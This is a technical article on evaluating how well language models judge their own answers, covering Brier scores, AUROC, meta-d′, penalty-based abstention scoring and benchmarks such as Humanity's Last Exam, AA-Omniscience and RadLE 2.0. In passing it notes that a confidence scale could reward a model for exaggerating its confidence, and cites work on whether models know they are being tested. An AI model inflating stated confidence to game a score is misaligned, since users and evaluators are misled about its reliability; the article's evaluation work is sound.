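The first term is calibration, which statisticians call reliability. The *resolution* term, which lowers the score, measures how much the groups' accuracies differ from overall accuracy. The base-rate term, *a*(1 − *a*), depends only on how many answers are right. The equation is exact here because every answer in a group has the same confidence, but it is approximate with wider bins.

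| Model | Calibration | Resolution (subtracted) | Base rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.00001 | 0.1125 | 0.24 | 0.1275 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. All its answers fall into one confidence group, whose accuracy necessarily equals C's overall accuracy, so its resolution is 0. Recalibrating A by replacing every 90% with 60% would make it identical to C and lower its Brier score to 0.24, but no further. B's Brier score is lower than C's by almost exactly B's resolution, 0.65 × (0.846 − 0.6)² + 0.35 × (0.143 − 0.6)².

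*ConfidenceBench* (2026) ranks models by Brier score and describes the model with the lowest score as the best calibrated, which is a little loose because the Brier score includes two terms besides calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate of the fifteen models, with 82.7% right, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Brier score, 0.103. A human tester got only 70.5% right but still scored 0.105.

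Five of the fifteen models did worse than 0.1875, which is what a blind guesser with four options scores by always stating 25%. That guesser would beat C as well, despite knowing nothing. The reason is the base-rate term, which is 0.1875 at 25% accuracy and 0.24 at 60%. Dividing by it makes the comparison fairer:

Brier skill = 1 − Brier score / (*a*(1 − *a*))

The guesser and C both have a skill of 0, B has 0.47 and A has −0.38. The human tester in *ConfidenceBench* has a skill of about 0.50.

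### The effect of difficulty

Changing the difficulty of the questions can change all of these numbers even when the model's judgment stays the same. If A took an easier test and got 90% right, its calibration error would fall from 0.30 to 0, even though it still assigns 90% confidence to every answer.

AUROC is less obviously affected, but B's score shows how it can mislead. Suppose the 65 questions that B answers with 85% confidence are school arithmetic and the other 35 are olympiad problems. B could then score 0.83 just by recognising olympiad problems. Within each set, every answer has the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. A user who can already see which problems are hard would learn nothing more from B's confidence.

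To check for this, the evaluator can divide the questions into bands of similar difficulty, calculate AUROC within each band and average the results. The share of other models or people who get a question right is a reasonable measure of its difficulty. *GRACE* (2025) makes a related adjustment for quiz questions that reveal their clues one at a time. It weights a model's result at each clue by the share of human players who haven't yet answered correctly, so confident answers count more, for or against the model, while most players are still stumped.

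There is evidence that much of models' apparent self-knowledge is knowledge of how hard the questions are. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) collected yes-or-no confidence judgments from 20 frontier models on six benchmarks. On tests of factual recall and information retrieval, a single factor accounted for most of the variation in confidence, which suggests that the models largely doubted the same questions. On every benchmark, the link between confidence and performance collapsed once Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which all the models agreed.

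The paper's title may overstate this result. Questions on which 20 models agree probably include most of the very easy and very hard ones, where any confidence signal works best, so removing them would weaken the link between confidence and correctness even for a model with real insight into its own abilities. A signal of difficulty is still useful, since a system that declines hard questions makes fewer errors, but it doesn't show that a model can tell which of its answers to similar questions are right.

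Another remedy is to match models on forced accuracy. Psychologists often do this with people. *Intention offloading*, a study of when people set themselves reminders, adjusted the difficulty of two perceptual tasks so that everyone got about 70% right. With language models, an evaluator can draw a different set of questions for each model from one large bank, so that each gets about 60% right.

The evaluator should choose the matched sets using an earlier run or other models' results. Using the same answers that the test scores would distort the outcome, because a set with many of a model's confident mistakes will make it look overconfident. Matching also gives the stronger model harder questions, which may differ in kind as well as difficulty. Difficulty bands avoid that problem by keeping the questions the same, so using both methods is worthwhile when the question bank is large enough.

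### Meta-d′

Psychologists have a measure designed to remove the effect of accuracy. It comes from *signal detection theory*, which models how an observer tells two kinds of thing apart, such as positive and negative sentences. The theory treats the evidence from each sentence as a point on a line. The points for each kind of sentence form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the curve for positive sentences is further to the right. The distance between the centres of the two curves is d′ ("d-prime"). The observer says "positive" when the evidence is to the right of a cutoff, and is more confident the further the evidence is from that cutoff.

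An evaluator can estimate d′ from the answers alone:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, the positions are about 1 and −1, so d′, the difference between them, is about 2.

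The same evidence determines both the answer and the confidence, so d′ limits how well confidence can separate correct answers from wrong ones. In this model, an ideal observer with finely graded confidence and no bias towards either answer would have an AUROC of 0.66 at 69% accuracy, 0.80 at 84% and 0.90 at 93%. An AUROC of 0.66 could therefore reflect ideal use of the evidence if accuracy is 69%, but would reflect poor use of it if accuracy is 93%.

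*Meta-d′* is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings the model actually gave. Dividing it by the model's own d′ gives the *M-ratio*:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the answers, and 0 means they reflect none of it. The ratio can exceed 1 if the model gets more information between answering and rating, for example by checking its work.

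*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

| Model | Measure | Positive or negative | Speech or writing | Missing "the" |
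|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | d′ | 3.24 | 2.31 | 2.84 |
| | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| | M-ratio | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | d′ | 3.24 | 2.52 | 1.26 |
| | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| | M-ratio | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Mistral Medium | d′ | 3.27 | 2.30 | 1.24 |
| | AUROC | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| | M-ratio | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Judged by AUROC, GPT-5 is much worse at assessing its answers about speech and writing than its answers about sentiment, but the M-ratio indicates that it is equally good at both and that the speech task is harder for it. Across the nine combinations, AUROC rose and fell with d′ (a rank correlation of 0.9). The two measures can also rank results differently. DeepSeek on sentiment has a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech, but a lower M-ratio.

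Another cause of the drop in AUROC is that, outside the sentiment task, the models used only part of the five-point scale, which creates ties and pulls AUROC towards 0.5. A model's M-ratio can also vary between tasks, as Mistral's did when it fell from 0.90 to 0.69.

Research on people broadly supports the M-ratio, with reservations. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures and found that the traditional ones depend strongly on task performance, while the M-ratio depends on it only weakly. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) also found that the M-ratio depends somewhat on task performance, and reported that it gives quite inconsistent results when the same people take a test of ordinary length twice.

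A more basic objection for language models is that most questions people ask them are open-ended, and Cacioli points out that d′ has no clear meaning without a choice between two options. Some researchers therefore treat "right" and "wrong" as the two options. But d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction, and differences in the ratio between models reflect the shape of their confidence distributions.

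Cacioli made this mistake in earlier versions of his paper, which ranked models by M-ratio. The July 2026 version withdraws those results. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey from the same month, still cites the earlier claim, that M-ratio reverses the AUROC ranking, as a reason to prefer models with a high M-ratio.

The objection seems to apply to Dai and Wang too. They report M-ratios from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2 on three question sets, but they calculate d′ from how confidence differs between right and wrong answers. The objection affects their practical finding less, because meta-d′ calculated this way still measures discrimination. They found that meta-d′ was higher for every model when they asked for confidence from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from 1.42 to 1.52.

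Cacioli's replacement works for any kind of question. If a model's accuracy is *a*, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, before seeing the model's confidence, is H = −*a* log₂ *a* − (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*) bits. The score is the share of H that knowing the confidence removes. At 60% accuracy, H is 0.97 bits. Knowing B's confidence reduces it to 0.61 bits on average, so B scores 0.36/0.97, or 37%. A and C score 0.

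On the trivia questions, the four small models' scores on this measure ranged from 15% for Gemma 2 to 30% for the base version of Llama 3 8B, which was the least accurate of the four. All four scored lowest on science and technology. The measure ranked the models in the same order as AUROC on both of Cacioli's question sets. It adjusts for overall accuracy but not for a mixture of easy and hard questions, so the questions still need to be split into difficulty bands.

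Corrections to the paper also show how much marking errors can distort measures of judgment. An earlier version reported that ranking the four models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. The automatic marker had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. Better marking raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by 13 points and moved it from first to third for informative confidence. The inverse relationship weakened on the trivia questions and disappeared on the other set.

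### How many questions are enough

The table gives rough margins for each measure. The accuracy and AUROC rows show 95% margins for a model like B. The calibration row shows the ECE that even a perfectly calibrated model would typically get by chance if its answers were spread evenly over ten bins. The M-ratio margins come from Servajean and Servajean's results with 10,000 sentences per task, scaled to the smaller test.

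| Measure | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced accuracy | ±10 points | ±3 points | ±1 point |
| AUROC | ±0.08 | ±0.02 | ±0.01 |
| ECE from chance alone | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| M-ratio | not usable | ±0.2 to ±0.4 | ±0.05 to ±0.12 |

ECE can't be negative, so chance variation in a small test makes a well-calibrated model look worse than it is. B's figure of 0.003 comes from an invented example. On a real test of 100 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model with B's two confidence levels would typically have an ECE of about 0.04.

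The precision of an AUROC estimate depends more on the number of wrong answers than on the number of questions. A model that gets 96% of 1,000 questions right has only 40 wrong answers, so the margin of error on its AUROC is about ±0.07, nearly as wide as B's on 100 questions. Telling apart two models whose AUROCs differ by 0.05 takes about 1,000 questions each if both get 60% right, or somewhat fewer if they answer the same questions and the same ones tend to be hard for both.

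A reasonable minimum is therefore 1,000 questions, including a few hundred that the model gets wrong. Separate results for each difficulty band require more questions. The M-ratio needs at least 10,000 two-way choices. Servajean and Servajean used 20,000 for the sentiment task, where the models made few errors. An evaluator can estimate the margin for any of these measures by repeatedly drawing a sample of the same size from the test's questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the measure each time. Cacioli did this 2,000 times for each estimate.

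### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* is the best-known benchmark to publish a calibration error beside accuracy. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, then calculated the RMS calibration error, which was above 70% for every model at launch.

Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks models by accuracy and lists calibration error beside it. In autumn 2026, the leader answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39%. The runner-up answered 46.5% correctly and had an error of 20%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 46.1% correctly and had no calibration error listed. The table shows some of the other entries, with model names from Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

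| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% |

The runner-up and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are matched on accuracy, so the 31-point gap between their calibration errors is a real difference in calibration. But it doesn't show which model is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. At that accuracy, a model that gave 97% confidence on every question would get Gemini's calibration error, and one that always gave about 67% would get the runner-up's, though neither model's confidence would distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Publishing AUROC would show which model does this better, and it can be computed from the confidences and marks that evaluators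 already collect.

Calibration errors are harder to compare between models of different accuracy. Models that answered more than 30% of questions correctly had calibration errors between 20% and 57%, while those that answered less than 10% correctly had errors between 69% and 89%. If a model always stated 90% confidence, its calibration error would fall from 85% to 45% as its accuracy rose from 5% to 45%, so part of the progress since launch is probably due to better answers rather than better judgment. But accuracy doesn't explain all of the difference, because errors ranged from 34% to 72% among models with about 20% accuracy.

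Phan and colleagues rejected any question that leading models could answer, which also made the early models look more overconfident than they would in ordinary use. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. On a test made only from the 100 questions it got wrong, its calibration error would be 90%. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, but they may make some of the same mistakes.

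Errors in the answer key also increase the measured calibration error. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised the benchmark's questions and answers. With the revised set, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40% to 48% and its calibration error fell from 56% to 49%. On the revised questions alone, calibration error fell from 74% to 45%, because many answers previously counted as confident mistakes were right.

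## Scoring with a stated penalty for errors

Calibration error and AUROC describe a model's confidence, but most users see only whether the model answered. An evaluator can score that decision directly with an *open rubric*, a test question that states the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0 points and a wrong answer −3 points. By the threshold rule t = L/(1 + L), with L = 3, the model should then answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

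The evaluator repeats the questions at several penalties. When the penalty L is 0, the model should answer everything, so its score is its forced accuracy. As L rises, the model should withhold its least reliable answers first, and the score depends on how well it identifies them. Running the same questions under a *closed rubric*, which gives the model only the question, shows how it behaves without being told about scoring.

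### Where models A, B and C should stop

The invented models A, B and C from the last section each get 60 of 100 questions right. A is always 90% sure and C is always 60% sure. B is 85% sure of 65 answers (55 right) and 14% sure of the other 35 (5 right). The table shows how many questions each would answer if it obeyed the threshold exactly, and its score in points per 100 questions.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | A | B | C |
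|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Answers 100, scores 60 | Answers 100, scores 60 | Answers 100, scores 60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Answers 100, scores 20 | Answers 65, scores 45 | Answers 100, scores 20 |
| 3 | 0.75 | Answers 100, scores −60 | Answers 65, scores 25 | Answers none, scores 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | Answers 100, scores −300 | Answers none, scores 0 | Answers none, scores 0 |

(At L = 9, A's confidence is exactly at the threshold, so it expects to break even either way. The table assumes that it answers.)

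The break-even penalty for a group of answers is again the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. For A and C, that is 60/40, or 1.5. C stops answering at that penalty, because 60% confidence corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. A keeps answering until the penalty reaches 9, so it loses points at every penalty between 1.5 and 9, even though its confidence implies a gain. B should drop its 35 weak answers once the penalty L passes 5/30, about 0.17, and the other 65 once L passes 5.5. Because its stated confidence in those 65 is 85%, it keeps giving them until L reaches about 5.7, and it loses few points as a result.

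A penalty of 3 gives all three models different scores. A penalty of 1 gives A and C the same score, although only C is calibrated, and a penalty of 9 gives B and C the same score, although only B can rank its answers. An evaluator can't tell in advance which penalty will be informative for a given model, which is a good reason to use several.

### The experiment on SimpleQA

In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues ran this kind of test on four frontier models, including Gemini 3 Pro, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, describes the design. Each model answered under an open rubric at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, and also under a closed rubric. The closed rubric didn't show the model the penalty, so the researchers scored one set of replies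 at all four penalties. GPT-4.1 graded the replies, and the experiment cost about $2,800.

They also tried a simple way of reducing errors, which was to ask the model each question twice and replace the answer with "I don't know" if the two replies disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, whether this consistency check counts as an improvement depends on the scoring rule.

| Measure | Without the check | With the check |
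|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scoring unstated | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Score, stated penalty of 1 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The check lowered accuracy by 10 points but raised the penalised score by 9, so whether a developer adopted it would depend on which measure they used. If the check also removed about 10 points of right answers when the model was told the penalty, it must have removed about 19 points of wrong ones. Roughly a third of the answers it discarded would then have been right, and it would raise the score at any penalty above about 0.5. This is only an estimate, because the model may have answered differently once it knew the penalty.

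Stating the penalty seems to have helped Gemini less than the check did. If the model had answered every question under the closed rubric, it would have been right on 0.71 of them and wrong on 0.29, for a score of 0.42 at L = 1. Any abstentions would have raised that score. So stating the penalty raised the model's score by at most 0.04.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below zero, which is worse than always abstaining. A calibrated model that followed the stated rule would score below zero only by bad luck, since every answer it chose to give would have a positive expected score. These models must therefore have been right on fewer than 75% of the questions they answered at L = 3 and fewer than 90% at L = 9. The scores alone can't show whether the models overestimated their chances or had reasonable estimates and didn't apply the penalty to them.

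SimpleQA tests recall of short facts, so the experiment is better evidence about the scoring method than about reasoning. Two wrong attempts at a mathematics problem might agree more or less often than two wrong attempts at a SimpleQA question, so the check would need separate testing in mathematics.

### What models do with announced payoffs

Zong and colleagues developed *I-CALM*, a prompt that asks the model for its confidence and announces 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Under this scoring, the model should answer only if its confidence is above 0.7. The prompt also gives the model five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. After every abstention, they made the model guess, which helps to show whether a failure lies in its reasoning or in its judgment of when to answer.

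To measure whether abstentions fall on the right questions, Zong and colleagues calculate

J = share of wrong answers withheld − share of right answers withheld

J is 1 if the model withholds all its wrong answers and none of its right ones, and 0 if it withholds both equally often. GPT-5 mini withheld 63.6% of its wrong answers and 19.2% of its right ones, so its J was 0.44. The table compares I-CALM with a simpler method, in which the evaluator asks the model for its confidence and withholds the least confident answers until coverage matches I-CALM's. The last two columns follow from the published coverage and error rates on PopQA.

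| Model | Coverage | J, evaluator's cutoff | J, I-CALM | Right when it answered, I-CALM | Average payoff, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 0.48 | 0.44 | 65% | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 68% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 0.28 | 0.49 | 49% | 0.21 |

Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved J by an average of 28.7% across three percentage changes, but most of that average comes from Llama's 78%. GPT-5 mini, the only model they tested with extreme payoffs, did slightly better when the evaluator applied the cutoff.

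All three earned less than the 0.4 points per question they would have got by always abstaining. They chose which answers to withhold much better than chance, but they answered too often for the stated payoffs. Simply telling GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" when uncertain would have earned it 0.45, even though its J was lower with that instruction, at 0.35. This is possible because J measures how well a model withholds errors while keeping right answers, regardless of what either is worth, whereas the payoff depends on whether the model withholds enough.

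The extreme payoffs show how loosely GPT-5 mini's behaviour follows the arithmetic. The first row matches the results for I-CALM without its five principles.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

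Raising the penalty for errors a hundredfold should have made the model abstain on all but its surest answers, but it made almost no difference. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 had a large effect. Abstaining was then worth forty times as much as a right answer, so the model should always have abstained, but it still gave two-thirds of its right answers. The model seems to respond to the general suggestion that abstaining is good rather than work out a threshold.

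Other parts of the prompt mattered too. When Zong and colleagues stopped asking GPT-5 mini for its confidence, coverage fell from 56% to 25% and J fell from 0.44 to 0.30, so the model abstained more and was worse at choosing when to answer. When they removed the payoffs instead, coverage rose to 76% and J fell to 0.33. They also compared the full prompt with versions that lacked the principles or the reward for abstaining, and the full prompt had the highest J in 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set. An evaluator who copies only the payoffs from this prompt should expect different results.

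### Ravikumar's sweep

In his September 2026 position paper, Ravikumar proposes scoring a model at every threshold from 0 to 1 by rescoring the replies it has already given, without running the model again. The model scores higher than a program that always abstains if, and only if, its accuracy on the questions it attempted is above the threshold. That accuracy is therefore the highest threshold at which the model is worth consulting.

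| Model (SimpleQA, 2024) | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Worth consulting up to t = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 0.21 |

Of the eight models Ravikumar compared, o1-preview ranked first at L = 1 but fifth at L = 2, because the higher penalty for its many errors outweighed its lead in right answers. These models are old and are included only to illustrate the method.

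Unlike the open rubric, rescoring can't show whether a model would have been more careful had it known that errors would be heavily penalized, because the replies stay fixed. Running the model again at each stated penalty tests this directly but takes several times as much compute. Ravikumar also points out that a proper curve of errors against coverage requires the model's confidence on every question, and he recommends that new benchmarks collect it.

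He would publish three other things alongside the sweep. Abstention rates would distinguish a model with 85% accuracy that rarely abstains from an equally accurate one that abstains on 40% of the questions. Separate results for different kinds of question would show where abstaining was correct. A measure such as the Brier score, calculated on the answers the model gave, would test its calibration. These figures are comparable only between models with similar coverage, because a model that answers only easy questions will look better calibrated for that reason alone.

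Ravikumar also asks for an audit across languages and groups of people. A model behaves well if it abstains on medical questions in Swahili because it lacks the knowledge, but not if it abstains more often in Swahili than in English on questions it could answer equally well in both. The overall abstention rate is the same in both cases, so he recommends telling them apart by comparing accuracy on attempted questions of equal difficulty.

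It is less clear where such scores should appear. Kalai and colleagues want the main accuracy benchmarks to change their scoring, because a separate test of abstention would have to counteract all the benchmarks that reward guessing. By contrast, a separate test can deal with a habit like opening too many replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word hardly affects a model's other scores. Ravikumar would first add secondary scores to existing benchmarks and make them the main scores once they ranked models in usefully different ways. This would let developers keep comparing new results with old ones. But he also observes that HELM and AbstentionBench have not changed how leaderboards rank models, which suggests that such scores can remain secondary for a long time.

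### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* already ranks models by a penalised score. Its headline index, right answers minus wrong ones, is the score at L = 1 and runs from −100 to 100. It tells models that abstaining is better than answering wrongly, but that would be true at any penalty above zero, so the instruction alone doesn't imply a threshold of 0.5.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' page for version 1.1 lists Gemini 4 Carbon first on the index with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon is second lowest, and Command A+ is third at 14%. Version 1.1 left out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than on the original version, and the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 across 86 models, which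 eases the concern that models had memorised answers.

The hallucination rate counts wrong answers as a share of all replies that weren't right, including abstentions, though its name suggests the share of a model's answers that are false. A model can therefore lower the rate by abstaining when it would otherwise have answered wrongly. Three invented models show the effect.

| Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Index |
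|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 93 | 2% | 29% | 3 |
| 60 | 4 | 36 | 10% | 6% | 56 |
| 95 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 5% | 90 |

More than a quarter of the answers from the model with 5 right answers are false, compared with one in twenty from the model with 95 right answers, yet the first model has an excellent hallucination rate and the second has the worst possible one. A low rate is still useful because it shows that the model usually abstains when it can't answer. But it doesn't show how much knowledge the model has, or whether the answers it withheld were wrong.

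The same thing probably explains part of Gemini 4 Argon's result. It isn't among the top three on the index, so its score is at most 46. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.1's figures imply a hallucination rate of about 69%.

### RadLE 2.0

The rankings differ even more clearly in RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. It gave 16 models and a panel of radiologists 200 cases to diagnose. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each model had to rate its confidence from 0 to 4 and could reply "I don't know". A right diagnosis at high confidence earns 10 points, a wrong one at high confidence loses 10, and "I don't know" scores 0. The maximum score is 2,000.

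| Index | What it measures | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of cases diagnosed correctly | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Confidence-weighted score | Right and wrong diagnoses, weighted by confidence | Claude Fable 5 |
| Handover | Reliability and number of the model's own diagnoses, and whether it passes uncertain cases to a specialist | Muse Spark 1.1 |

The radiologists scored 988.7 on the confidence-weighted index, and the best model scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as accurate as the radiologists, so a difference in competence can't account for much of its deficit of at least 230 points. A model would gain about 230 points by replacing 23 fully confident misdiagnoses with "I don't know". The test's developers say that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. Open-weight models and those trained for medicine attempted almost every case and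 were often wrong.

The confidence scale may reward models for exaggerating their confidence. Suppose that each lower level of confidence also has equal gains and losses, only smaller. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points at full confidence, but only 1 point if it stakes 5. To maximize its expected score, it should claim full confidence whenever it is more than 50% sure and abstain otherwise. The Brier score avoids this problem because a model gets its best expected score by stating its true confidence.

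The lab hasn't yet published a full paper. With 200 cases, each model's accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain. Even with more cases, the three indexes would probably still rank models differently, since they reward different behaviour.

### Objections to penalty scoring

Chatbot users rarely state a penalty for errors. A model that is cautious only when the prompt states the penalty may therefore score well under an open rubric and still mislead users. The closed-rubric run is closer to ordinary use, and the evaluator can still score it at any penalty. Comparing that score with the open-rubric score at the same penalty shows how much the model improves when the prompt states the penalty. A large improvement is useful to a company that can state a penalty in its product's instructions, but it shouldn't count in favour of a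 model that will run without such instructions.

Any one penalty is also arbitrary. With L = 1, a wrong answer cancels one right answer, which may suit a quiz but would be reckless for drug doses. Publishing scores for several penalties helps, but readers rarely know exactly how much harm an error does. A rough estimate is often enough. On *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Fable 5.1 got about 9 points more right than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 points more wrong, so their scores are equal when L is about 0.5. To choose between them, a reader only has to decide whether an error does more or less than half as much harm as a right answer does good. A leaderboard could publish the values of L at which its top models tie, and the exact penalty would then matter only to readers whose own penalty is close to one of those values.

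A more difficult objection is that obeying a stated threshold may show only that a model follows instructions. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), a study of gpt-oss-20b, raises the related question of whether incentives change a model's accuracy by changing its capability or only its threshold for answering. It recommends keeping the tasks the same and varying only the wording of the incentive. Forced guesses help to separate capability from threshold. In Zong and colleagues' experiments, adding payoffs and principles to the prompt only modestly changed the error rate over all questions, including forced guesses, so the prompt mainly affected which answers the models gave rather than withheld.

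To score well, a model must follow the instruction and also have some knowledge of which of its answers are worse. If it responded to a higher penalty by abstaining more often at random, its coverage would fall but its accuracy on the remaining questions would stay the same. That accuracy rises only if the answers it gives up are worse than the ones it keeps. An evaluator can also compare a model's decisions on the same question at different penalties. Abstaining at L = 1 but answering at L = 9 is inconsistent, and a model that does this more often than random variation would explain isn't applying a threshold.

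The objection is stronger in the other direction, since a model can judge its answers well and still handle the payoffs badly. GPT-5 mini's failure to respond to a hundredfold penalty looks like an example. An evaluator can check for this by collecting the model's confidence on every question, applying the threshold to it, and comparing the resulting score with the one the model got by deciding for itself when to answer. If applying the threshold gives a much higher score, the model's confidence is usable but the model acts on it badly. A developer can work around that by having the surrounding software decide when to answer. If both scores are low, the confidence itself is poor and no threshold will help much.

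A penalised score still mixes competence with judgment, as the rescored SimpleQA results showed. At L = 1, a model with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones ties with a model that has 22 right, 2 wrong and 76 abstentions. Ravikumar accepts that a score at a single threshold has this problem and relies on the sweep to address it. The sweep helps when readers look at the scores at every threshold, but averaging them into one figure mixes competence and judgment again.

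The reason is easiest to see on an equivalent scale where a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. Take an answer with confidence c, and let y be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that obeys the rule gives this answer at every threshold below c and abstains at every threshold above it. Its average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is cy + (1 − c²)/2, which is the same as (1 + y − (c − y)²)/2. Averaging over all the questions gives

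average score = (1 + forced accuracy − Brier score)/2

For A, B and C this comes to 0.64, 0.74 and 0.68. The three have the same accuracy, so these results differ only because of their Brier scores. When accuracy differs, a more knowledgeable model can make up for worse confidence estimates, just as it can on *AA-Omniscience*.

An evaluator can reduce this mixing by comparing each score with what was possible at the model's own forced accuracy, *a*. A model that answered exactly the questions it would get right would score *a* at any penalty. A calibrated model that couldn't rank its answers at all would do best by answering everything or nothing, so it would score *a* − (1 − *a*)L or 0, whichever is higher. Call that the floor. Then

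share of the possible gain = (score − floor)/(*a* − floor)

At L = 1, the floor for A, B and C is 0.20, so B gets (0.45 − 0.20)/(0.60 − 0.20), or 63% of the possible gain, while A and C get none. At L = 3, the floor is 0. B gets 42%, C gets 0%, and A gets −100% because it lost points through overconfidence.

If Gemini 3 Pro's forced accuracy on SimpleQA was about 0.71, its floor at L = 1 was 0.42, and it got about 14% of the possible gain without the consistency check and 45% with it. Changing forced accuracy by a few points would change these percentages noticeably, so the evaluator should measure forced accuracy on the same questions with a stated penalty of 0. The percentage of possible gain, like AUROC, is best calculated within groups of similarly difficult questions.

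## Testing whether reasoning training helps or harms judgment

Reasoning training usually raises a model's forced accuracy. Its effect on judgment is harder to measure because the trained model also writes far more text on each question. An evaluator who compares only the finished models can't tell whether a difference in judgment comes from the training's changes to the model or from the extra text.

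### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator should compare a reasoning model with the model its developers started from, because an unrelated model would also differ in size and training data. Both models should get the same prompts and the same pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions.

Next, the evaluator keeps the reasoning model fixed and changes only how long it reasons. With an open model, the evaluator can stop the reasoning after a set number of tokens and insert the marker that begins the final answer. Other models have a switch that turns reasoning on or off, or an effort setting. At each length, the evaluator records forced accuracy, AUROC, and the abstention rate on each version of the questions.

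Testing whether reasoning training harms judgment requires measuring abstention on both unanswerable and answerable questions. Suppose training lowers a model's abstention rate from 70% to 50% on unanswerable questions and from 20% to 5% on answerable ones. If abstaining on an unanswerable question counts as a hit and abstaining on an answerable one as a false alarm, d′ rises from 1.37 to 1.64. The model distinguishes the two kinds of question slightly better, but it is also more willing to answer both. Its users will see more unwarranted answers, though changing the prompt might fix that.

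### AbstentionBench's three experiments

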